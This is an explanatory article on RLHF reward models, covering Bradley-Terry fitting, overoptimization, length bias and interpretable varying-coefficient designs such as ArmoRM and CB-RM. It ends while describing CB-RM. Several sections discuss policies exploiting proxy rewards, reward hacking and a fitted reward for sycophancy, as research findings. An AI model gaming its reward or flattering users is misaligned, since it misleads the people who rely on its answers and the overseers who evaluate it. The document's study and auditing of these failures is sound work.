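# Interpretable reward models whose criteria change with context

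## Reward models and the preferences they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and outputs a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use these numbers to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy. Training pushes the policy towards responses that score well, so odd standards in the reward model carry over into the assistant's behaviour.

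The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect judgements about responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

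Preferences are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. The first is automatic checks of mathematics and code against a known solution. The second is rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses before a formula combines the results into one number. Learned reward models are still used where no answer key exists, for what Lambert describes as matters of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

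### Collecting comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons, in which a judge reads a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and marks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, on some 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Two labellers agreed on the better response 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reward models trained on some labellers' rankings predicted the other labellers' choices almost as often, 69.6% of the time.

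A comparison records only which response the labeller preferred. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but switched to truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluations because those were what the researchers really cared about. The training labels do not show on which prompts putting helpfulness first decided the outcome.

Many developers now use another language model as the judge. A well-known judge prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to disregard length, and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Only the verdict reaches the reward model. Graded ratings usually lose detail too, because developers reduce them to a winner and a loser. A pair rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3, as Wang, Xiong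 and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning winners and losers into scores takes a rule that links the two. The usual one is nearly a century old. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's work of 1929 on the playing strengths of tournament competitors, which Bradley and Terry put into its standard form in 1952. Under this model, the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

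P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two rewards into a probability, and a difference of zero gives 50%. If the rewards are 2.0 and 0.8, the difference is 1.2. Since e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, the probability is about 1/1.30, or 77%.

To fit the model, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over all comparisons:

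loss = −log σ(r(x,y_chosen) − r(x,y_rejected))

The loss is 0.26 if the judge in the example chose the first response and 1.46 if the judge chose the second. Each comparison pushes on the reward difference with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model had assigned to the judge's choice, so less probable choices change the model more. The strength is 0.23 for the first response and 0.77 for the second.

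The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 77%. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, since judges compare responses to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. If a recipe scores 3 and a piece of legal advice scores 1, for example, the scores are no reason to rank the recipe higher.

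The formula also forces all responses into a single order. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of rewards can reproduce their preferences. Fang and colleagues explain this limit by noting that ten items have 45 pairwise probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry model has to match with nine free parameters.

### One number, no reasons

The standard reward model is a converted language model. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a hidden state for each, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. Normally a final layer maps the last hidden state to a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next word comes from those scores. To make a reward model, developers take that layer off and put in a linear one with a single output:

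r(x,y) = v · h(x,y) + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, v is a list of learned multipliers, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant that cancels in every comparison. In the openly available Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, h and v have 4,096 entries each.

The score is a weighted sum of 4,096 terms, but it is hard to interpret because the terms have no names and most of the evaluation happens earlier, in the layers that compute h. A correct but rude answer and a polite but wrong one can both score 0.8, with nothing in the output to distinguish them. A model that outputs one score and no named intermediate quantities is called a black-box reward model.

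*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes the effect as a collapse of several dimensions of quality into a single score. It also claims that a single score can never express some dimensions. That seems too strong, since rubric scores are often combined into a single number before training too. A black-box reward model, however, leaves no record of how the number was produced.

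*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tests whether the reasons for a score can be recovered afterwards from the Skywork reward model. The model's hidden state is a sum to which each of its 32 layers adds two terms, so the score splits exactly into one share per term. Nadaf then swapped the activity of single components between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how far the score moved. If the shares were reasons, the components with the largest shares should have moved the score most, but the rank correlation between share and effect averaged −0.26. An exact split can therefore fail to identify what drives a score, and the same caution applies to splits into named criteria.

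### Training against the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. A larger n selects more strongly for responses that the reward model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, researchers measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses from the new policy π, where π_ref is the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as the new policy favours responses that were unlikely under the old one. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton,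 2022) computes it as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

In most reinforcement learning of this kind, the policy maximizes its average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The ideal policy under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales. With the earlier rewards of 2.0 and 0.8, the better response's probability relative to the other response grows by a factor of e^1.2, about 3.3, when β = 1, and by a factor of about 11 when β = 0.5. The policy therefore depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still train different assistants.

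The learned score only approximates what people want. Researchers call the score being optimized the proxy reward, and they hold back a more trusted score, the gold reward, to check the result. Collecting enough human judgements is expensive, so experimenters often use a large reward model as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used one with six billion parameters to label comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and could then measure both scores at every stage of optimization.

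Overoptimization means that a policy's true quality falls while its proxy reward keeps rising. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward first climbed as the policy moved away from its starting point and later declined. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy score, but that score is an imperfect measure of quality.

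Collecting more comparisons improves results, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved for a simplified setting that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies closely matched this law. Under it, doubling the number of comparisons lets a developer usefully increase the KL divergence by only about 0.7.

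### Length as a hidden criterion

The best-studied fault of proxy rewards is a preference for long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public datasets. On WebGPT, a collection of human judgements about answers to open questions, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, and training against that reward lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens. To estimate how much of the gain in reward was not due to length, they grouped responses into 20-token length bands and measured the gain within each band, which was 2% of the total gain. On technical questions from Stack Exchange it was 53%, perhaps because answers there were already close to the length limit.

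Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward and rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. This suggests that length alone can account for much of an apparent improvement. It does not prove that the learned reward was worthless, because the simulated judges may favour length themselves, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. The output of a black-box reward model does not mention length, and the researchers found its influence through a series of experiments they ran because they already suspected it.

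Reward models can also favor shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using a wrong answer, a short correct answer (about 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older model picked the correct answer over the wrong one more reliably when the correct one was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data specifically to remove the preference for length, were less reliable when it was padded. Yet Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these overcorrected models, still shows a positive rank correlation of 0.27 between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of mixed tasks. The two findings need not conflict, because longer answers on the benchmark may be better. But any single figure for how such a model treats length needs to specify the prompts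 it covers.

Removing the well-known hidden preference for length is not enough either. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model. Its responses became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly in free-form text, though multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Neither of these two changes appeared without the penalty. The experiment covers only one policy and one reward model, but a plausible explanation is that qualities that occur together in the data can substitute for one another, so penalizing one leads the policy to rely more on another.

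### What an auditor wants to know

Auditors inside and outside the developer's company want to know which qualities raise a reward model's score. Wang and colleagues imagine a model whose high score for a response breaks down into 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length. The breakdown would make the model's bias toward long responses easy to see. With a black-box model, an auditor has to suspect length first and then build a test for it, and any quality that nobody thinks of goes untested.

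How much a quality should count depends on the context. Wang and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily on prompts that could easily draw out a dangerous answer and much less on a request for help with mathematics. A reward model that reversed these weights might still look sensible on average.

The auditor then compares the reward model with a stated standard, such as a published rule that harmlessness outranks helpfulness when a user asks for something dangerous. InstructGPT shows why someone has to write the standard down. The same team set different priorities for training and evaluation, so a reward model that matched the training priorities could fail an audit against the evaluation priorities. If a reward model computed its score from named criteria, with weights that change with the prompt, the auditor would have numbers to check against the rule, provided that those numbers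 describe what actually determines the score.

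## What a varying-coefficient reward model is

A varying-coefficient reward model scores a response on several named criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, and adds up the scores using weights that depend on the prompt:

r(x,y) = w₁(x) c₁(x,y) + w₂(x) c₂(x,y) + … + w_K(x) c_K(x,y)

The criterion score c_k(x,y) is the number that response y to prompt x receives on criterion k, and the model multiplies it by the weight w_k(x). The gate is the part of the model that computes the weights from the prompt. Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM has a gate, and CB-RM and VRM also compute their weights from the prompt.

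The weights do not depend on the response, so two answers to the same prompt share them. The difference between their rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses, then splits into one term per criterion:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = Σ_k w_k(x) [c_k(x,y₁) − c_k(x,y₂)]

Each term is one criterion's contribution. It is zero if the criterion's weight is zero or if both responses score the same on that criterion.

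### A worked example

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products to mix for a stubborn stain. Response 1 gives a recipe but doesn't mention the fumes. Response 2 warns that some mixtures give off toxic gas and suggests a single product. The scores below are invented.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
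| Response 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

If the model uses weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety on every prompt, it scores response 1, the dangerous recipe, higher. Helpfulness contributes 0.28 in favour of response 1 and safety contributes 0.21 in favour of response 2. The difference of 0.07 gives a 52% chance that a judge prefers response 1. If the gate classifies the prompt as hazardous and swaps the weights, the contributions become 0.12 and 0.49, and the judge has a 59% chance of preferring response 2. An auditor could tell from these numbers that the safety score determined the result.

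A developer could fix this case without a gate, but no fixed weights can handle both this prompt and a second one about sharpening a kitchen knife. If the two weights sum to one, response 2 wins on the first prompt whenever the weight on safety is above 4/11 (about 0.36), so a fixed weight of 0.4 would work. On the knife prompt, a plain set of instructions scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, while an answer full of warnings scores 0.7 and 0.9, so the plain instructions win only if the weight on safety is below 1/3. No fixed weight meets both conditions, so a model needs weights that change with the prompt to choose both the warning about fumes and the plain instructions about knives.

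That holds if the criterion scores stay as they are, but they depend on the prompt too. If the safety score reflected how little harm comes from knife-sharpening advice, the plain instructions might get 0.85, and a fixed weight of 0.4 would then produce the right choice on both prompts. Context can therefore enter through the weights, where an auditor can see it, or through the criterion scores, where it is much harder to see.

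### Varying coefficients in statistics

The formula comes from regression. An ordinary linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of measured variables, and each variable has one constant coefficient. Fan and Zhang (2008), in *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, credit Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) with introducing a version in which the coefficients are functions of another variable, and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with extending it. For an outcome with average value m, measured variables X₁ to X_p and a further variable U, the model is

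m(U,X) = a₁(U) X₁ + … + a_p(U) X_p

Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu explained the idea in the manual for their software, *A Package of C and Fortran Routines for Fitting Local Regression Models* (1992). They called a surface "conditionally parametric" in u if it has a simple form in u when the other variable, v, is held fixed. In the linear case that form is β₀(v) + β₁(v)u, a straight line in u whose intercept and slope may change with v.

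Applied researchers wanted such models because constant coefficients were often implausible. In Fan and Zhang's example, the effect of a policy on a country's economic growth rate depends on how developed the country already is. A study of infant mortality in China let the coefficients of a logistic regression vary with time, because the influence of each risk factor changed as the country did. Its model is closely related to a varying-coefficient reward model, since the Bradley-Terry model is also logistic.

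In an earlier paper, *Statistical Estimation in Varying Coefficient Models* (1999), Fan and Zhang related daily hospital admissions in Hong Kong over two years to levels of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and dust, using coefficients that changed over time. Their method estimates the coefficients for a given date by fitting a regression to the days around it, giving the nearest days the most weight. Using a wider range of days averages out more noise but blurs real changes in the coefficients.

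In a reward model, the prompt replaces the date and the criterion scores replace the pollutant levels. The formula is the same, but the inputs differ in two ways. The criterion scores usually come from another language model, whereas instruments measured the pollutants. Prompts also have no natural order as dates do, so a neural network has to learn which prompts should receive similar weights.

The prompt also affects both the weights and the criterion scores, whereas the date in the Hong Kong study was separate from the pollutants. Fan and Zhang's review describes a related problem: when the coefficients depend on a combination of the same variables they multiply, some relationships can be written in more than one way. For example, X₁X₂ could be X₁ with a coefficient of X₂, or X₂ with a coefficient of X₁.

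### Fixed weights and weights from a judge

Many reward models have named criteria but use the same weights in every context. In *From Constitutions to Control*, for example, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scored items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scored candidate responses on each item and also ranked the responses, and they fitted one weight per item to predict the rankings. They then edited weights by hand and trained policies on the responses that scored highest.

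The edits had the intended effects. Raising the reward for conservative argument, and lowering it for liberal argument by the same amount, made three policies more conservative, even on political topics that the researchers had kept out of training. Raising the reward for fulfilling requests made responses more helpful but also more harmful. This may be partly because a fixed weight applies to dangerous and harmless requests alike. A gate could in principle raise the weight only on harmless requests, though it would have to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

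Context still affects the score in this fixed-weight model, because the scoring instructions take it into account. For example, Gaebler and colleagues specify that a factual answer should not be marked down for omitting critical feedback when the user didn't need any. The knife example also relied on scoring instructions that account for context.

Weights can also vary by prompt without a learned gate. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o receives each training question and its criteria, and assigns the criteria non-negative weights that sum to one. The main method then adjusts these base weights during training. The base weights fit the formula, but they record how important GPT-4o rates each criterion. A gate fitted to comparisons instead estimates how much each criterion mattered to the judges, which may differ from anything they or the developer would have stated. Some systems also have a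 language model write new criteria for each prompt.

### Weights that vary by person

People disagree, and one set of weights per prompt cannot represent that. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that ignores who is asking has to disappoint almost half of them every time, or everyone about half of the time. Their reward-feature model instead computes

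r_h(x,y) = w_h · φ(x,y)

where h is a person, w_h is that person's list of weights and φ(x,y) is a list of features that everyone shares. The features come from comparisons by many raters. To serve a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the new weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 simple properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After seeing ten comparisons from a new rater, the reward-feature model predicted that rater's other choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. The test favours the reward-feature model somewhat, because the simulated raters also added up weighted features. In another experiment, which used existing reward models as the raters,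 the model matched or beat the simpler alternatives in most cases.

These weights measure how much a person values a feature across all prompts, so a user's weights are the same for bleach and for algebra. An auditor of the cleaning example would want to know how much each feature matters for that particular prompt. The features also have no names, so an auditor might learn that a user puts a weight of 1.4 on feature 7 without knowing what feature 7 measures. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed qualities such as safety, which would help. A model's weights could also depend on both the person and the prompt.

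### Adapting to examples without showing weights

Other reward models adapt to a person or a purpose by taking example comparisons as input along with the prompt. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a model that takes up to 16 examples and outputs a utility and a confidence score for each response. The difference between two utilities gives the predicted preference probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the confidence score governs the certainty of that prediction. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew.

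A developer can steer this model by changing the examples, and an auditor can read them, but the output doesn't show what the model inferred from them. If every preferred example is both safer and longer than the rejected one, the model might have learned to favor either quality, and the utility would not show which.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) analyses a much simpler model of this type, a single-layer transformer that receives known features. For each example, the model takes the difference in features between the two responses, with a sign that depends on which one the person chose. It averages these differences and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix learned in training. The result works as a list of weights for the new person, so this model does have explicit weights that a researcher could print out.

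However, they would often be wrong. Sun and colleagues proved that for some people the predictions stay biased even with unlimited examples, because the average is a curved function of the true weights and one fixed matrix cannot correct for the curvature for everyone. Adding response times removes the bias. Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptation from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformers, but their proof supports only a narrower claim about their architecture. Logistic regression on the same binary choices recovers the weights when the features are known and the comparisons are varied enough, and Barreto and colleagues fit their weights this way.

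### Why the formula alone explains nothing

We can write any reward function in varying-coefficient form. For example, we can label a black-box reward R(x,y) "helpfulness", give it a weight of 1, and give all other criteria a weight of 0. The formula then holds exactly, but we learn nothing about R from it.

The trick also works with weights that look sensible. Suppose the displayed weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, and the safety scores are accurate. Define

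helpfulness = (R − 0.7 × safety) / 0.3

and the weighted sum equals R again. If R gives the dangerous cleaning recipe 2.0 and the warning 0.8, their "helpfulness" scores come out as 6.2 and about 0.57. The model prefers the recipe by 1.2, exactly as the black box did, while its weights suggest that safety comes first. The made-up helpfulness score contains a hidden term that cancels the safety score.

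Requiring both scores to lie between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because the displayed weights would then rule out some outcomes. Helpfulness could contribute at most 0.3 to any comparison, so a safety gap of more than 3/7, or about 0.43, would decide the outcome whatever the helpfulness scores were. The gap in the cleaning example is 0.7, so the recipe would have to lose with these weights.

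In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) discuss models of the form f(x) = θ(x) · h(x), where a neural network computes the coefficients θ. Without further constraints, they write, such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) also cautions that giving contributions a separate structure does not guarantee that they are meaningful. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute the interpretability of linear regression to three properties: its variables are tied to observations, each coefficient measures the contribution of one variable, and the contributions are added together. The varying-coefficient formula guarantees only the third property.

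To regain the rest, they required the concepts to be few and interpretable, and the coefficients to stay nearly constant when the concepts change slightly. The second requirement matters because the same input determines both the coefficients and the concepts in their models. A small change in one concept can therefore also shift the coefficients, and the displayed coefficient then misstates the concept's effect. They added a training penalty for this mismatch.

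A reward model whose weights depend only on the prompt avoids part of this problem. For a fixed prompt, the weights are constant, so with a safety weight of 0.7, raising a response's safety score by 0.1 while the other scores stay the same always raises the reward by 0.07. The weights can still differ between prompts, and two phrasings of the cleaning question could receive very different weights unless the gate's design or training prevents it.

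The guarantee also disappears if the weights may depend on the responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that which criteria matter, and how much, becomes clear only once the prompt and both responses are known. For example, factual accuracy should far outweigh politeness when the prompt asks a factual question. This may well describe how people judge, but it allows too much for an auditable model, because whenever the criteria disagree, some choice of weights justifies either verdict. Weights that change from pair to pair could also produce circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

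Even weights that depend only on the prompt can be too flexible. In a dataset with one comparison per prompt, a gate that could assign any non-negative weights to each prompt could match the judge's choice whenever at least one criterion favoured it. Rankings of several responses to one prompt leave less freedom, since one set of weights has to account for every comparison among them. Statisticians also limit flexibility by restricting the coefficient functions themselves. In *A Pliable Lasso* (Tibshirani and Friedman, 2017), each coefficient can change only through a linear function of a few modifying variables, such as age or gender, which limits overfitting. A gate that used a short list of prompt properties, such as whether the user asks about something hazardous, would be easier to check than one that used the full text.

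The criteria also need restrictions. Gaebler and colleagues required each item to capture a single behaviour, with higher scores always meaning more of it. They therefore scored overly harsh and overly soft feedback separately, because the weight on a single scale with faults at both ends would have no clear meaning. Some qualities cannot be judged from one response. Agreement with a user, for example, may be sincere or sycophantic, so their grader compares the response with fresh responses to a version of the prompt that leaves out the user's opinion. These definitions make it harder for a score to reflect other things that predict the judge's choice. However, 89 items produce a long list of contributions, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted to keep the number of concepts small to avoid such long lists.

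### What the case for auditability assumes

Six premises, each of which could be false, underlie the argument that an auditor can use the weights to learn which criteria decide a score and in which situations.

1. The criteria measure what they are named for. A safety score should rise when an answer becomes safer, and it should not rise merely because the answer gets longer or adds a disclaimer.

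2. The displayed weights drive the score. If the model adds a learned correction after the weighted sum, the correction could decide comparisons that the weights appear to explain. A large weight on a criterion that hardly differs between responses is also misleading.

3. The data determine the weights. If quite different weights predict the same preferences equally well, the ones on display reflect an accident of training.

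4. Developers can estimate the weights precisely enough from the comparisons they have. In the cleaning example the verdict changes at a safety weight of 0.36, so an estimate of 0.5 with a margin of error of 0.2 would not settle which response should win.

5. The structure survives comparison with black-box models on accuracy, and it holds up when a policy optimizes against it. A developer who finds that the interpretable model predicts preferences badly, or that policies exploit it easily, will train with something else, and an audit of the interpretable model would then say little about the assistant that people use.

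6. A reader of the weights can find faults. Gaebler and colleagues did find a reward for sycophancy among their fitted weights and corrected it, but they had built the model themselves and had one weight per item to inspect. An outside auditor of a varying-coefficient model would face a different set of weights for every prompt.

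## Three models that compute weights from the prompt

ArmoRM, CB-RM and VRM differ in where the criteria get their meaning, which data determine the weights, and whether training can change criteria and weights at the same time.

### ArmoRM: criteria first, weights second

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM in 2024 from an ordinary black-box reward model based on Llama-3 8B, Meta's language model with eight billion parameters. They removed the layer that outputs the single score, froze everything else and attached 19 linear outputs, one per criterion. Each output computes its criterion score from the hidden state h at the last token of the response:

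c_k(x,y) = v_k · h(x,y)

Linear regression sets the multipliers v_k by minimizing the squared difference between c_k and the responses' ratings on criterion k. Because the layers are frozen, the team could compute all hidden states once, store them and run the regression on a CPU.

The ratings come from eight public datasets. HelpSteer supplies helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback supplies an overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and a second helpfulness rating. Five criteria concern code, one is a safe-or-unsafe label, and three are general quality scores from other collections. The eighth dataset, on mathematics, shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following criterion. Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the two helpfulness criteria separate because the raters and instructions differed. Two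 hundred people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback.

No response has ratings on all 19 criteria, and the regression skips the missing ratings. The output for code readability was therefore trained only on answers about code. ArmoRM also computes it for poems and recipes, where it is unclear what it measures.

Most of the criterion scores rise with verbosity. Weights that cannot be negative would pass this preference on to the reward, so Wang and colleagues subtract some of the verbosity score from every criterion score:

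c_k′ = c_k − λ_k c_verbosity

Each λ_k is chosen so that the corrected score has a rank correlation of zero with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. The correction is right on average for that dataset, but each λ_k is the same for every prompt. The correction can therefore wrongly lower an answer's score on requests where detail makes the answer better.

The gate comes last. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the model computes anyway on its way to the response. A neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units turns this into 19 numbers a_k(x), and a softmax function makes them positive and scales them to sum to one:

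g_k(x) = e^(a_k(x)) / Σ_j e^(a_j(x))

The reward is the sum of g_k(x) c_k′(x,y). To train the gate, the team froze the criterion scores as well and used about a million comparisons from ten datasets, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β [r(x,y_chosen) − r(x,y_rejected)])

The learned scale β is needed because the weights sum to one and the ratings lie between 0 and 1. Without β, even a full point of difference would give a probability of only 73%. With β at its starting value of 100, a difference of 0.02 gives 88%.

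Using a single β for all prompts can make the weights partly reflect how predictable the judges are, as well as what they value. Suppose that judges nearly always agree about legal questions but choose between poems almost at random. The gate can make its predictions about poems less certain only by moving weight to criteria on which poems tend to score alike, or to criteria that tend to cancel each other out.

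ArmoRM first learns its criterion scores from ratings, then learns the weights from comparisons. Training the gate cannot change the criterion scores, which gives some protection against the problem described earlier, in which a made-up "helpfulness" score absorbs whatever the other criteria leave unexplained. The protection is incomplete because the frozen layers had already learned from preference data. Some criteria also rate the response as a whole, so an auditor learns very little from a large weight on "overall quality".

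### Reading ArmoRM's weights

The verbosity correction changes which numbers an auditor should read. Multiplying out the reward gives

r(x,y) = Σ_k g_k(x) c_k(x,y) − [Σ_k g_k(x) λ_k] c_verbosity(x,y)

The gate's outputs g_k are all positive, but the final weight on verbosity can be negative. This weight changes with the prompt because the g_k do.

On the model's download page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, Wang and colleagues list the three largest final weights by magnitude for one prompt, a request for synonyms of "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following.

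The request has nothing to do with code, yet code complexity gets nearly four times the average gate output of 1/19. A plausible explanation is that the code-complexity output, which was trained only on code, responds to something else in ordinary text that helps to predict preferences. The gate's loss rewards correct predictions whatever the criterion is called. One example can't show how common such weights are, but it shows that a criterion's name can fit its training data and still be misleading on other text. On the same example, the five predicted HelpSteer scores were 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, reasonably close to the dataset's ratings of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2.

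For any one prompt, ArmoRM is mathematically close to a black-box reward model. Both multiply the hidden state by a list of numbers, which one can picture as a direction. A standard reward model uses the same direction for every prompt, while ArmoRM's gate combines 19 fixed directions into a new one for each prompt. Nadaf therefore did not replace the gate with a single direction when adapting interpretability tools to ArmoRM, although the tools use the unweighted average of the 19 directions for some aggregate analyses.

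### What others have built on ArmoRM

ArmoRM beat the black-box model it was built on in RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, and other researchers soon adapted its design. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) kept the gate but replaced each criterion score with a range of possible scores. For every criterion, several linear outputs each predict one quantile, such as the value that 10% of ratings fall below. For that quantile, the regression loss penalizes predicting too high nine times as heavily as predicting too low by the same amount. The gate then averages the criteria separately at each quantile.

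The average reward is still a weighted sum of the average criterion scores, so the varying-coefficient formula holds. Dorka used the extra information to train a policy that avoids responses with a substantial chance of a low score, and the policy produced fewer extremely bad responses. The combined result only partly fits Dorka's description of it as a mixture that can show conflicting preferences as separate peaks. For example, if two equally weighted criteria are certain to score 0 and 1, averaging their quantiles gives 0.5 with certainty, which hides the conflict.

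Other successors dropped the gate. Li (2025), writing for the RLHFlow project that released ArmoRM, fitted five HelpSteer2 criteria to a larger reward model and put a small decision tree on top. The tree applies at most three tests to the differences between two responses' scores, such as whether one response's helpfulness score is at least 0.03 higher, and outputs the probability that the first response is better. A person can read the whole tree, but its rules depend on the prompt only through the criterion scores. It also outputs a preference between two responses instead of a score for each.

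*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) takes the plain average of five criteria. It presents this as a way to judge every response by the same standard and to have each criterion contribute exactly one fifth of its score to the reward. But a gated sum can be divided among its criteria just as exactly. The advantage of the plain average is that it has no learned weights to misread, though its fixed weights can't change with the prompt.

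Researchers also use ArmoRM's criterion scores without the gate. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grades trained policies by ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and takes their simple average as the overall result, which therefore depends on the quality of the criteria but not on the gate.

### CB-RM: ten criteria for every comparison

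Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues designed CB-RM partly to avoid problems they saw in ArmoRM (*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, 2025). A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts people can understand, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. CB-RM's concepts are ten criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability.

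CB-RM predicts a Gaussian distribution for each criterion score. The difference between two responses' scores is also Gaussian, with a mean equal to the difference of their means and a variance equal to the sum of their variances. If two answers have correctness means of 1.2 and 0.4 and variances of 0.09 and 0.16, the difference has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under these predictions, the first answer is probably more correct, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

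In CB-RM, a separate small network, the gate, computes ten weights from the prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores. The gate has no softmax, so a weight can have any size and either sign. It can therefore penalize verbosity on some prompts and reward it on others without a separate correction. It can also shrink all ten weights when judges are hard to predict, which ArmoRM's gate cannot do. However, the size of a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the score it multiplies.

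That scale comes from the labels. Laguna and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two responses was better on each criterion, and trained the criterion scores to predict its answers. The difference between two responses' scores on a criterion therefore works roughly like a reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model, but it predicts which response is better on that criterion instead of overall. Criteria whose labels are easy to predict will tend to have larger score differences, whether or not judges care about those criteria.

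The two networks are small and take their input from Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. They train together, with equal importance given to the loss on criterion labels and the loss on overall preferences. GPT-4o's labels therefore constrain the criterion scores only loosely, and joint training can distort the safety score slightly if that improves the preference predictions. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that concept bottlenecks can leak information in this way.

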